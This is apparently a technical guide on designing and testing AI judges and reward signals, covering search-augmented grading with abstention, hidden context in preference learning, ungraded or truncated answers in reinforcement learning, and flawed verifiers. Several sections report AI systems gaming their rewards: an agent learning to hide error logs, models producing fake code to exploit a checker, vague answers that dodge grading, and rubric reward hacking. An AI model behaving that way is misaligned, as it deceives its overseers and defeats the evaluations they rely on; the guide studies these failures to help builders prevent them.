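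Some judges make the opposite mistake of trusting a record too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, which newer documents often replace. Four judges graded answers that cited a replaced document. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence announcing the replacement. In some runs they also received a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries.

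For 24 of the answers, the deleted entry made the record list the old document as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these errors when it had only the documents, but only 1 when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Changing the record's line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, the three judges caught most of the errors it had made them miss, but they also went back to flagging some documents that were still valid. A builder who gives a judge search results should include such a warning and measure false alarms as well as caught errors.

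### Grade from memory, search, then abstain

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues use search only when the judge is unsure:

1. The judge grades the answer from memory. If its confidence reaches the first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise, software sends the original question to a search engine and adds the top three results to the prompt. Each has a title, a short extract and a web address.
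3. The judge grades the answer again. If its new confidence reaches the second threshold, the system accepts the new verdict.
4. Otherwise, the system abstains.

Let v₁ and c₁ be the verdict and confidence from memory, v₂ and c₂ those after the search, and t₁ and t₂ the two thresholds. The output is

- v₁ if c₁ ≥ t₁,
- v₂ if c₁ < t₁ and c₂ ≥ t₂,
- no verdict otherwise.

The paper states the same rule in terms of entropy.

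One of the study's questions asks who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The answer being graded was Steve Carell, but the correct answer is Johnny Depp. Working from memory, Qwen3-14B marked the Carell answer correct and called it "a well-documented fact". After a search returned pages naming Depp, the model marked it incorrect. The table shows this item on each route, using invented confidence values and thresholds of 95% for memory and 90% after search.

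| Route | Verdict from memory | Verdict after search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept from memory | Correct, 97% | No search | "Correct", which is wrong |
| Accept after search | Correct, 80% | Incorrect, 96% | "Incorrect", which is right |
| Abstain | Correct, 80% | Incorrect, 70% | No verdict |

The main weakness is in the first route, where a confidently wrong judge skips the search that would have corrected it. A stricter first threshold makes this rarer but sends more items to search.

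If the results are inconclusive, the search prompt tells the judge to use its "best judgment", so a confident second verdict may still come from memory. A builder could have the judge return "insufficient evidence" instead.

The procedure sets both thresholds together because they share one error target. It tries every pair of thresholds, calculates a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the combined error rate for each, and keeps the pair that accepts the most verdicts with a bound within the target. The target therefore doesn't limit the error rate of the searched verdicts on their own. Suppose the calibration set contains 200 verdicts accepted from memory, with 10 errors, and 150 accepted after search, with 20 errors. The error rates are 5% and 13%, but the combined rate is only 8.6%. A builder who needs a limit on the searched verdicts alone has to calibrate the two stages separately.

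### What search added

Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four public sets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA and HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers, and four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged them. The researchers split each set in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The table shows average coverage when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

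| Question set | Memory only, 20% error target | With search, 20% target | With search, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 12% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 0% |

Search helped less with answers from the larger Llama model. For the same judge on NQ-Open, it raised coverage from 22% to 47%.

A 20% target permits one wrong verdict in five, which is too many for most uses. At a 5% target, the highest coverage for any judge on any set was 21%, and on NQ-Open it never exceeded 1%. Even with search, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 21% of the NQ-Open answers when it had to grade them all, and its confidence didn't identify enough of those errors. Fine-tuning the judge to predict its own errors raised coverage at the 5% target from 0% to 71% on PopQA, but only to 2% on NQ-Open and HotpotQA.

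Search made the judge less certain on 14% of PopQA items, 20% of TriviaQA items, 28% of NQ-Open items and 29% of HotpotQA items. Being less certain can be right when sources disagree or cover only part of the question, and the second threshold then lets the system abstain.

Some of the gain also comes from the search prompt rather than the retrieved evidence. In one comparison, the judge received the search prompt with no results in it. At the 20% target on HotpotQA, coverage was 5% from memory, 57% with the empty search prompt and 74% with real results. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came without any evidence. The paper's discussion leaves out the 57% result when it gives 7% as the highest coverage without retrieval. An empty results field may make the judge more likely to reject answers, which helps if many are wrong. A builder should run the same comparison before paying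 for search.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Because the main results use the best pair of thresholds found on the calibration data, the formal guarantee needs the Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 calibration examples, each stage can have up to 1,000 thresholds, giving up to a million pairs. Correcting for that many comparisons reduced coverage at the 20% target from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. Coverage fell only to 93% on TriviaQA and stayed at 100% on PopQA.

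Badshah and colleagues note that this correction is too severe, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts. A builder who wants the formal guarantee can test fewer pairs of thresholds. Five thresholds per stage give 25 pairs, which require at least 122 accepted verdicts without an error for a 5% target error rate, compared with 328 for a million pairs. The builder can instead choose one pair on part of the labelled data and test only that pair on the rest, which needs no correction.

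The guarantee also depends on the labels. In the main results, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, labeled whether each answer matched the reference, and the study treated those labels as the truth. If a judge disagrees with the labels on 20% of accepted verdicts and 5% of those labels are wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 25%. When exact text matching replaced Qwen2.5-7B's labels, Qwen3-14B's coverage on NQ-Open at a 20% target fell from 81% to 11%.

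Even careful matching misses correct answers that the reference omits. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people check answers to questions from two of the same sources, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They estimate that about 30% of the answers that reference-based labels marked wrong were factually correct. A judge scored against such labels loses credit for accepting one of these answers and gains credit for rejecting it.

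Search results also change after calibration. Badshah and colleagues repeated their TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later. The old and new sets of pages had an average overlap of 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, where 1 means identical sets. With the old thresholds, error rates stayed within every target, and coverage changed by at most 6 percentage points. This tested only changes in the search results, because the questions, answers and verdicts from memory were the same. Questions about current events could be less stable, because the correct answer can change too.

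### Compared with searching every time

*SAGE*, an earlier system from the same team, runs searches for every answer it grades. In each of three rounds, the judge writes a query, summarises the top results and notes what is still missing, and the next query targets that gap. A final call returns the verdict. Badshah and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions, using GPT-4o-mini to both write and grade the answers. The table shows each version's agreement (kappa) with the majority vote of three human graders, who had the reference answers.

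| Method | AmbigQA | HotpotQA | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| One search | 0.65 | 0.58 | 3.2 |
| One search, with a summary and check | 0.74 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 | 26.3 |

One search produced about half of the improvement on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and more than half on HotpotQA. A fourth round made the results worse because redundant and irrelevant material accumulated. Using a different search engine lowered kappa for three rounds on AmbigQA from 0.91 to 0.70.

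Three rounds cost about $4.30 per 1,000 answers at April 2026 prices, including $3 for the searches. The ten model calls took most of the time. More searching would not fix every error. In 100 cases where *SAGE* disagreed with the human majority, the most common cause was the judge misreading or misusing accurate evidence (32%).

The accuracy of *SAGE* and the two-threshold method can't be compared directly, because the studies used different judges and labels. Their running times can be, at least roughly. Let a be the share of verdicts accepted from memory, T_m the time for a verdict from memory, and T_s the time for a verdict with search. The two-threshold method takes T_m + (1 − a) × T_s on average, so it is faster than always searching only if

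a > T_m / T_s.

Given the times in the table, the method has to settle more than 52% of answers from memory to be faster than running one search for every answer. At the 20% target on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B settled 45% and Qwen3-4B only 9%, so neither would save time, though both would save search fees. If the second stage is instead the full three-round search, settling 45% from memory would reduce the average time from 26.3 to 16.1 seconds.

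Searching every time also catches errors that pass the first threshold because the judge was confident. A builder can estimate how common these errors are by using search to check a random sample of the verdicts accepted from memory.

### Search when the reference answer is incomplete

Search can also help a judge that has a reference answer. A match with the reference is usually reliable, but a mismatch may mean only that the reference is outdated or omits a valid alternative. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, that searches for evidence on each question and turns it into a short note. FactForm accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it finds a material error, and otherwise relies mainly on the note.

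The searches use only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence which evidence the grader finds. The grader can also reuse one note for every answer to the same question, so comparing many models takes fewer searches.

On 384 answers checked by people, FactForm's average error on correct answers was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.198 for a judge that had only the reference. But FactForm did worse on incorrect answers, with an average error of 0.073 compared with the other judge's 0.027. A builder who mainly wants to avoid approving wrong answers might therefore prefer the judge that had only the reference.

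### Facts that web search cannot supply

A web search can't find when a particular customer bought her headphones, or whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. It can find the usual return period or general medical advice, but these may only make the judge more confident without supplying the missing fact. Search also can't show what an agent did in a private system, so the judge needs the agent's log or an inspection of its environment.

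Public information can also be impractical to look up. The solar-cell questions often needed figures from hundreds of papers, so Han and colleagues computed the answers from a structured database instead of relying on passages.

The two-threshold method can use other sources in its second stage. For the refund reply, the builder would replace the web search with a query to the order database and recalibrate the thresholds. But memory can't supply the purchase date, so the system should query the database first. If the order record is missing too, the judge can give a conditional verdict or abstain.

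## Train on scores that were given with partial context

When a judge's verdicts are used for training, one wrong verdict can affect thousands of later answers. If the judge rewards the support agent for promising a refund, the agent will promise more refunds, even if the judge didn't know the purchase dates.

### How comparisons change a model

In the first of preference training's two stages, developers adjust a reward model's scores to make the graders' choices between pairs of answers as probable as possible. If 75% of graders prefer answer 1, the scores fit best when answer 1 leads by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1 points.

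In the second stage, the model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, set out the formula used by a common method called GRPO. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

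Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. One variant leaves out the division. An AI judge can also supply the scores directly, without a reward model.

### Hidden context turns training into a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as information that affects the graders' choices but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no data on income, so it scores information about the grant low, and the chatbot stops giving it to the students who need it.

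Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. The Borda count of answer a is the average probability that graders prefer it to an answer from the same pool:

BC(a) = (1/N) × Σ P(a preferred to b),

where the sum runs over all N answers b in the pool, and a counts as ½ against itself. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

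Suppose answer A is 1 point better than answer B for 60% of users and 10 points worse for the other 40%. Its average advantage is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points.

But each user picks the answer that is better for them, so A wins 60% of comparisons. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55, compared with 0.45 for B. The reward model ranks A first, with a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The lead would be the same if A were 1,000 points worse for the 40% of users who prefer B, because a comparison doesn't record how much worse an answer is.

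The ranking also depends on the other answers in the pool. Suppose the developers add an answer C, which the 60% rank last and the 40% rank between B and A. The Borda count is now 0.57 for A and 0.63 for B, so B ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Hidden context does little harm when it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, because the Borda ranking then generally matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when the context matters much more for some answers than for others, as with the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. A model fitted to numerical ratings converges on the average, but users with extreme preferences then have more influence, which carries its own risks.

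### Predict a distribution of scores

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a grader prefers answer a to answer b is then

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide spread suggests that the answer's value depends on something the reward model can't see. More data of the same kind would not remove that spread.

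The team tested this on a public dataset in which graders had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward models weren't given the criterion for each comparison. The team measured the effect of hidden context with r², the share of variation in scores that the visible text explains. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the criteria.

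The team also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with graders about helpfulness. The cautious versions ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range instead of the mean.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
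|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a distribution did worse than the standard model until the team used the low end of the range. The team tested only how the reward models ranked answers and didn't train a chatbot on those rankings.

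The method can't solve the example with answers A and B. If the data contains only those two answers, the reward model learns that graders are split 60 to 40, but not that the minority loses 10 points. A builder who knows what kinds of users there are can collect a score for each kind and choose the weights openly.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

In the Pell Grant case, the graders have information that the reward model lacks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who themselves lack information about what the model did. They form a belief about what happened and prefer the run that seems better. Standard training treats these preferences as fully informed, so it rewards runs for how good they look.

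Let J be the true average value of a model's behaviour and J_obs its average value as it appears to the evaluator. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the best possible behaviour:

- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates the model more (E⁺ is higher), and the model looks better as a result (J_obs is higher).
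- Overjustification: the evaluator underestimates the model less (E⁻ is lower), but the model's true performance is worse (J is lower).

They prove that if no behaviour both looks best and is best, the behaviour that looks best must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the evaluator tends to choose whichever option has the higher expected value given their beliefs, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the highest-scoring behaviour.

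This follows from the formula. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. That means either E⁺ goes up or E⁻ goes down.

In one of their examples, an agent is supposed to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that it never tried to install the program, or that it tried, failed and hid the error.

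Suppose an installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. The evaluator can recognise a success, but believes that only 10% of empty logs come from hidden failures, so it values an empty log at −0.6.

| Behaviour | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 0.0 | 2.7 |
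| Don't try | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Training on this feedback teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The agent benefits from hiding them unless the evaluator suspects a failure behind more than 83% of empty logs.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, an evaluator who takes silence as a sign that the agent didn't try will underrate the agent. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read, which is called overjustification. An AI judge that sees only the reply can create the same incentives, for example by rewarding a support agent for claiming that it checked eligibility.

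Training can correct for the evaluator's beliefs if the developers know them. The developers look for the values that would lead an evaluator with those beliefs to make the observed choices. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the installation example. Standard training, which takes each preference at face value, never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. The team attributes one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not fully determine the right values.

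Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs can leave such gaps. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the comparisons can't be used to learn how much the evaluator would mind that. When the feedback is enough to determine the values, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors. For complex tasks, the paper suggests modelling only the evaluator's expectations about features that matter. For an AI judge, supplying the missing log is usually simpler.

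### What reward to give when the judge abstains

When a judge abstains during reinforcement learning, the training software has to handle an answer with no score. Suppose a group of four answers has scores of 1, 1, 0 and unknown. The table shows the advantages under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

| What happens to the unknown answer | Each correct answer | Wrong answer | Unknown answer |
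|---|---|---|---|
| It scores 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| It gets the average of the others | +0.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| The software drops it | +0.33 | −0.67 | None |
| A better grader finds it correct | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| A better grader finds it wrong | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

**Scoring it 0** treats an answer the judge can't grade like a wrong one. This is unfair if the model could not have prevented the context from going missing. Suppose that in one run, a support agent checks the order record and correctly promises a refund, but the logging system loses the record check. In three other runs, the agent asks the customer for the purchase date, which the judge can grade without a log. Scoring the first run 0 would teach the agent to avoid looking up orders.

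If the judge can't grade any of the four answers, scoring them all 0 doesn't cause this damage, because all four advantages are then 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

**Giving the answer the group average** has the same effect in this example as dropping the answer. The effects differ if the software divides by the standard deviation, because an extra score at the average lowers the standard deviation and enlarges the other advantages. If the judge has a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, that probability is a better score than the group average. On average, it leads to the same advantage as the true grade would, but it has to be recalibrated as the model changes.

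**Dropping the answer** can protect answers that are hard to check. In the example, a wrong answer that the judge can grade receives −0.67, while an equally wrong answer that it can't grade receives no penalty. A model that is likely to fail therefore does better by being vague.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for answers that hit a length limit. It uses PPO, a training method in which a second model, the critic, predicts the average reward that GRPO would calculate from the group. If the software leaves truncated answers out of both models' training and the critic is accurate, training maximises the average reward among completed answers only, and doesn't directly encourage the model to complete more of them. The same mathematics applies when the software leaves out ungraded answers.

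Suppose a judge can grade 90% of a model's answers, and 70% of those are correct. After the model trains further, the judge can grade only 50% of its answers, and 80% of those are correct. If 40% of ungraded answers are correct in both cases, true accuracy has fallen from 67% to 60%. But the average reward among graded answers has risen from 0.7 to 0.8, so the model appears to be improving.

Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 coding problems. Rewards for completed answers rose, but the share of truncated answers approached 100%. Training was more stable and overall rewards were higher when they dropped truncated answers only from the main model's updates and kept them for the critic. The equivalent in the group of four is to count the unknown answer as 0 in the average but not update the model on it. The graded answers then receive +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5.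 Their total is positive, so training favours gradable answers without directly penalising the ungraded one. Even when the critic kept the truncated answers, reward dropped suddenly late in training, and each result comes from a single run.

Guessing a grade can be worse than giving none. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems without known answers. The model answered each problem eight times, and software tried to prove that the most common answer was correct. If the proof succeeded, every matching answer got a reward. The team compared four ways to handle problems where the proof failed. The table shows average scores in percent on nine benchmarks.

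| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for all eight answers | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Reward a randomly chosen answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Reward the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Penalise the most common answer and compare the rest | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Training with known answers, for comparison | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

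Giving all eight answers 0 has the same effect as dropping the problem. This scored an average of 4.8 points higher than rewarding the most common answer, because rewarding that answer reinforced popular mistakes. The team's method scored about 1.3 points higher still. It gives the most common answer a small penalty, which makes sense in mathematics because a failed proof is some evidence that the answer is wrong. A missing purchase date is not evidence of whether the refund reply is correct, so this method is a poor fit for missing context.

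Sometimes part of the grade is still available. *VICT* (2026), a training method for agents, adjusts the credit for individual steps using detailed evidence. If that evidence is missing or ambiguous, the adjustment is 0 and the step keeps the credit it got from the overall result. Similarly, a builder can leave out a rubric item that the judge can't grade. The software should then leave it out for every answer in the group, so that all the totals cover the same items.

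**Using a better grader** avoids both penalizing answers unfairly and protecting vague ones. The better grader may be a person, a stronger model, or a judge with access to the order database. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge of computer-using agents to decide when it has enough evidence and when to run another check. The judge's reward depends on whether its verdict was right and whether it ran any checks. A judge that never reaches a verdict gets the lowest reward, so a builder who wants it to abstain would have to change that rule.

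The builder doesn't have to pay for a grade on every answer. If a better grader checks a random quarter of the ungraded answers and each checked answer counts four times in training, the average effect is the same as checking them all, although the updates are noisier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

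How to treat an answer with missing context depends on why the context is missing. If the model caused the problem, for example by leaving out a log entry it was instructed to write, a penalty is fair. If a system fault affects every answer to a prompt, the builder can drop all of those answers. In other cases, it is safest to grade at least a sample of the answers. The builder should also track the share of ungraded answers during training, because a rise can be the first sign that the model is learning to avoid being graded.

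### Answers cut off at the length limit

Truncated answers are the best-studied case of this problem. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from the usual practice of penalising every answer that hit the length limit. The paper argues that this confuses the model because it can penalise sound reasoning just for being long.

The developers first dropped truncated answers from the training update, which they call overlong filtering. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%. Another change brought it to 38%, and adding a gradual length penalty then brought it to 41%. The full recipe reached 50%. Because the developers added the changes one after another, these gains don't show what each would achieve alone.

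The gradual penalty starts 4,096 tokens before the limit of 20,480. For an answer of n tokens, it is

- 0 if n ≤ 16,384,
- (16,384 − n) / 4,096 if n is between 16,384 and 20,480,
- −1 if n is above 20,480.

In this recipe, a correct answer normally scores 1, but one of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 because of the length penalty. This partial penalty discourages long answers before they reach the length at which they lose all credit.

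In later studies, the benefit of filtering depended on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that filtering helped at short limits, but that training without it worked better at 32,000 tokens because the model learned to be more concise. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a clear benefit at 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000, where filtering made answers longer. This may be because a short limit cuts off many good answers, whereas answers that exceed a long limit are often rambling.

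Two results don't fit this pattern. *DAPO* itself benefited from filtering with a limit of about 20,000 tokens. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that penalising truncated answers was better even at 8,000 tokens, where the limit initially cut off about 40% of answers. The penalty made the model more concise and left it able to improve when the limit later increased.

The gradual penalty has also had mixed results. In *VL Norm* (2025), which trained a small model on number puzzles, neither filtering nor the gradual penalty helped. Filtering produced the longest answers, and the gradual penalty produced the shortest, which limited what the model could explore.

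More recently, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, tried a compromise. It kept truncated answers in training if they were incorrect or repeated themselves, and filtered out the rest. Training was more stable than when it filtered out all truncated answers or none. The rule avoids penalising answers that the length limit may have cut off unfairly, but still penalises a model that can't stop.

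### How many wrong rewards training can tolerate

A judge that guesses instead of abstaining will give some wrong rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen3 8B to write short programs. Unit tests provided the correct rewards, but for a randomly chosen share of prompts, the researchers reversed the test results of every answer.

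With correct rewards, the model scored 89.0 out of 100 on held-out problems. Reversing the rewards in up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training can tolerate these errors because they tend to cancel out. If a share p of groups is reversed at random, the average advantage of each answer is (1 − 2p) times its correct value. When p is 20%, the training signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. Errors in individual answers did more harm. Reversing all the test results for 10% of answers lowered the best score by 3.6 points, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it by 0.9 points.

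A second study suggests the judge doesn't have to be expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks with different AI judges. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, a small open judge, scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge tested. Gemma cost 98.8% less than the frontier judges that graded the final results. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing these results, so a builder can't assume another cheap judge would do as well. One small model got worse when trained with the weakest judge.

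However, random errors are easier to deal with than errors that depend on what the answer contains, which Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a deliberately flawed checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved almost as usual. When it accepted wrong answers with a particular feature, the models learned to produce that feature.

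The damage depended on what else the model wrote when it used the feature. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", one model added the word to mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving too early. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy was then 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker.

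The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the correct number. When it accepted only close answers on one side of that number, it made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse because this pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

Real AI judges have similar flaws. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, three stronger judges checked the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit. All three rejected 39% of the new credits at the start of training and 65% at the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the wrong credits in the study were given for something absent or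 unstated, such as a claim the judge had inferred from context. A judge does something similar when it fills in a missing fact.

These findings are compatible. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow training, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse its progress. Missing context can cause either kind. If a logging fault deletes 5% of records at random, and the judge's guesses don't favour any type of answer, the errors are close to random. But a judge without the purchase date usually makes the same guess for the same kind of reply, and the agent can learn which kind gets the favourable guess.

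Suppose 70% of customers are within the 30-day refund window, and the agent can see the order record but the judge can't. The judge always assumes the purchase was recent, so it accepts every promise of a refund and rejects every refusal. The table compares an agent that checks the date with one that always promises a refund.

| Agent | Truly correct | Average reward with 30% random errors | Average reward from the judge without the date |
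|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the date | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always promises a refund | 70% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The judge misgrades 30% of the replies in all four cases. When the errors are random, the careful agent still scores higher, so training favors checking. But when the date is missing, the careless agent scores higher, and training teaches the agent to stop checking. A builder should therefore assume that missing context causes the harmful kind of error unless there is evidence that the gaps and the judge's guesses are unrelated to what the model writes.

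Using a fully informed judge some of the time can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a correct one at regular intervals. When the flaw had only stopped progress early, using the correct checker in one in ten training steps was mostly enough to restore progress. When the flaw had caused a collapse, they had to use the correct checker in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the feature that the flawed checker rewarded, but they learned to combine it with correct answers.

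## Test the judge and report what it left ungraded

High accuracy on complete cases doesn't show how a judge behaves when a fact is missing. A builder can find out by taking cases with known grades and removing information from them.

### The context-removal test

The test starts with cases that people have already graded with full information. The builder makes three versions of each:

1. **Full context.** The judge should return the known verdict.
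2. **Decisive fact removed.** The judge should abstain, or give a conditional verdict that names the missing fact.
3. **Irrelevant fact removed.** The known verdict still holds, so the judge should return it.

In the refund case, the decisive fact is the purchase date, and the irrelevant fact could be the date the customer opened her account with the shop. Both are dates, so a judge that abstains whenever a date is missing will fail the third version. A harder control is the clearance-sale case without its purchase date, where the policy settles the verdict without that date.

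Before running the test, the builder should replace each decisive fact with another plausible value and confirm that the correct verdict changes. The builder should also look for leftover clues, such as "arrived last week" or an order number that contains the date. Half of the replies should be correct and half wrong.

Suppose a builder runs 100 cases, and runs the full version twice to see how much the judge's grades vary when the input stays the same. The results below are invented.

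| Version | Verdict matches known grade | Verdict contradicts it | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, first run | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Full context, second run | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Decisive fact removed | 31 | 29 | 40 |
| Irrelevant fact removed | 84 | 7 | 9 |

The builder calculates three rates from these results:

- Missed abstentions are verdicts given without the decisive fact: (31 + 29) / 100 = 60%.
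- Needless abstentions are abstentions when only an irrelevant fact is missing: 9 / 100 = 9%.
- Verdict changes are verdicts that reverse when the irrelevant fact disappears. They have to be counted case by case. If 90 cases received a verdict in both the first full run and the version without the irrelevant fact, and 5 of those verdicts reversed, the rate is 5 / 90 = 5.6%.

The 31 matching verdicts still count as missed abstentions because the judge was guessing. With equal numbers of correct and wrong replies, about half of the guesses should match the known grade. If 55 of the 60 had matched, the builder would have to suspect that a clue had been left in the test cases. The guesses also show what the judge assumes. If it returned "correct" in 50 of the 60 cases, it was probably treating most purchases as recent.

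The second full run provides a baseline for the verdict changes. Its totals match the first run's, but suppose 4 of the 93 cases with a verdict in both runs reversed, two in each direction. That is 4.3%, so the 5.6% of verdicts that changed after removing the irrelevant fact is hardly more than normal variation.

Such cancellation is common in practice. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. In one comparison, they showed the models 16 other statements but still asked about only one. Qwen-3.5-4B changed 9 of 90 answers, yet it got 68 right both times. The nine changes involved six statements, and the model's answers to all six also varied when the researchers repeated an identical request. Without those repeats, the changes could have looked like an effect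 of the extra statements.

### What the patterns mean

The most useful single number is how much more often the judge abstains when the decisive fact is missing than when the irrelevant one is. It serves the same purpose as paired discrimination in the tests of agent judges. The table shows four hypothetical judges.

| Judge | Abstains without decisive fact | Abstains without irrelevant fact | Difference |
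|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| B | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| D | 90% | 5% | 85 points |

Judge A fills gaps with assumptions. It may need an explicit "Unknown" option, or code that checks for required facts before accepting a verdict. Judge B abstains when almost anything is missing, so its prompt should list the facts that each rubric item depends on. Judge C abstains often, but for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. A builder who looked only at its 40% abstention rate on incomplete cases might think the judge had detected some of the gaps. Judge D behaves as intended.

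If verdicts changed much more often than they do between identical runs, the judge would have a different fault. It would be relying on details that shouldn't affect the grade.

The builder should report missed and needless abstentions separately, because *ClinDet-Bench* found that a prompt can reduce one kind of error and increase the other. A test with 100 cases can identify a judge that usually guesses when it should abstain, but it can't separate two judges whose rates differ by a few points, because a missed-abstention rate of 60% would have a 95% interval from about 50% to 69%.

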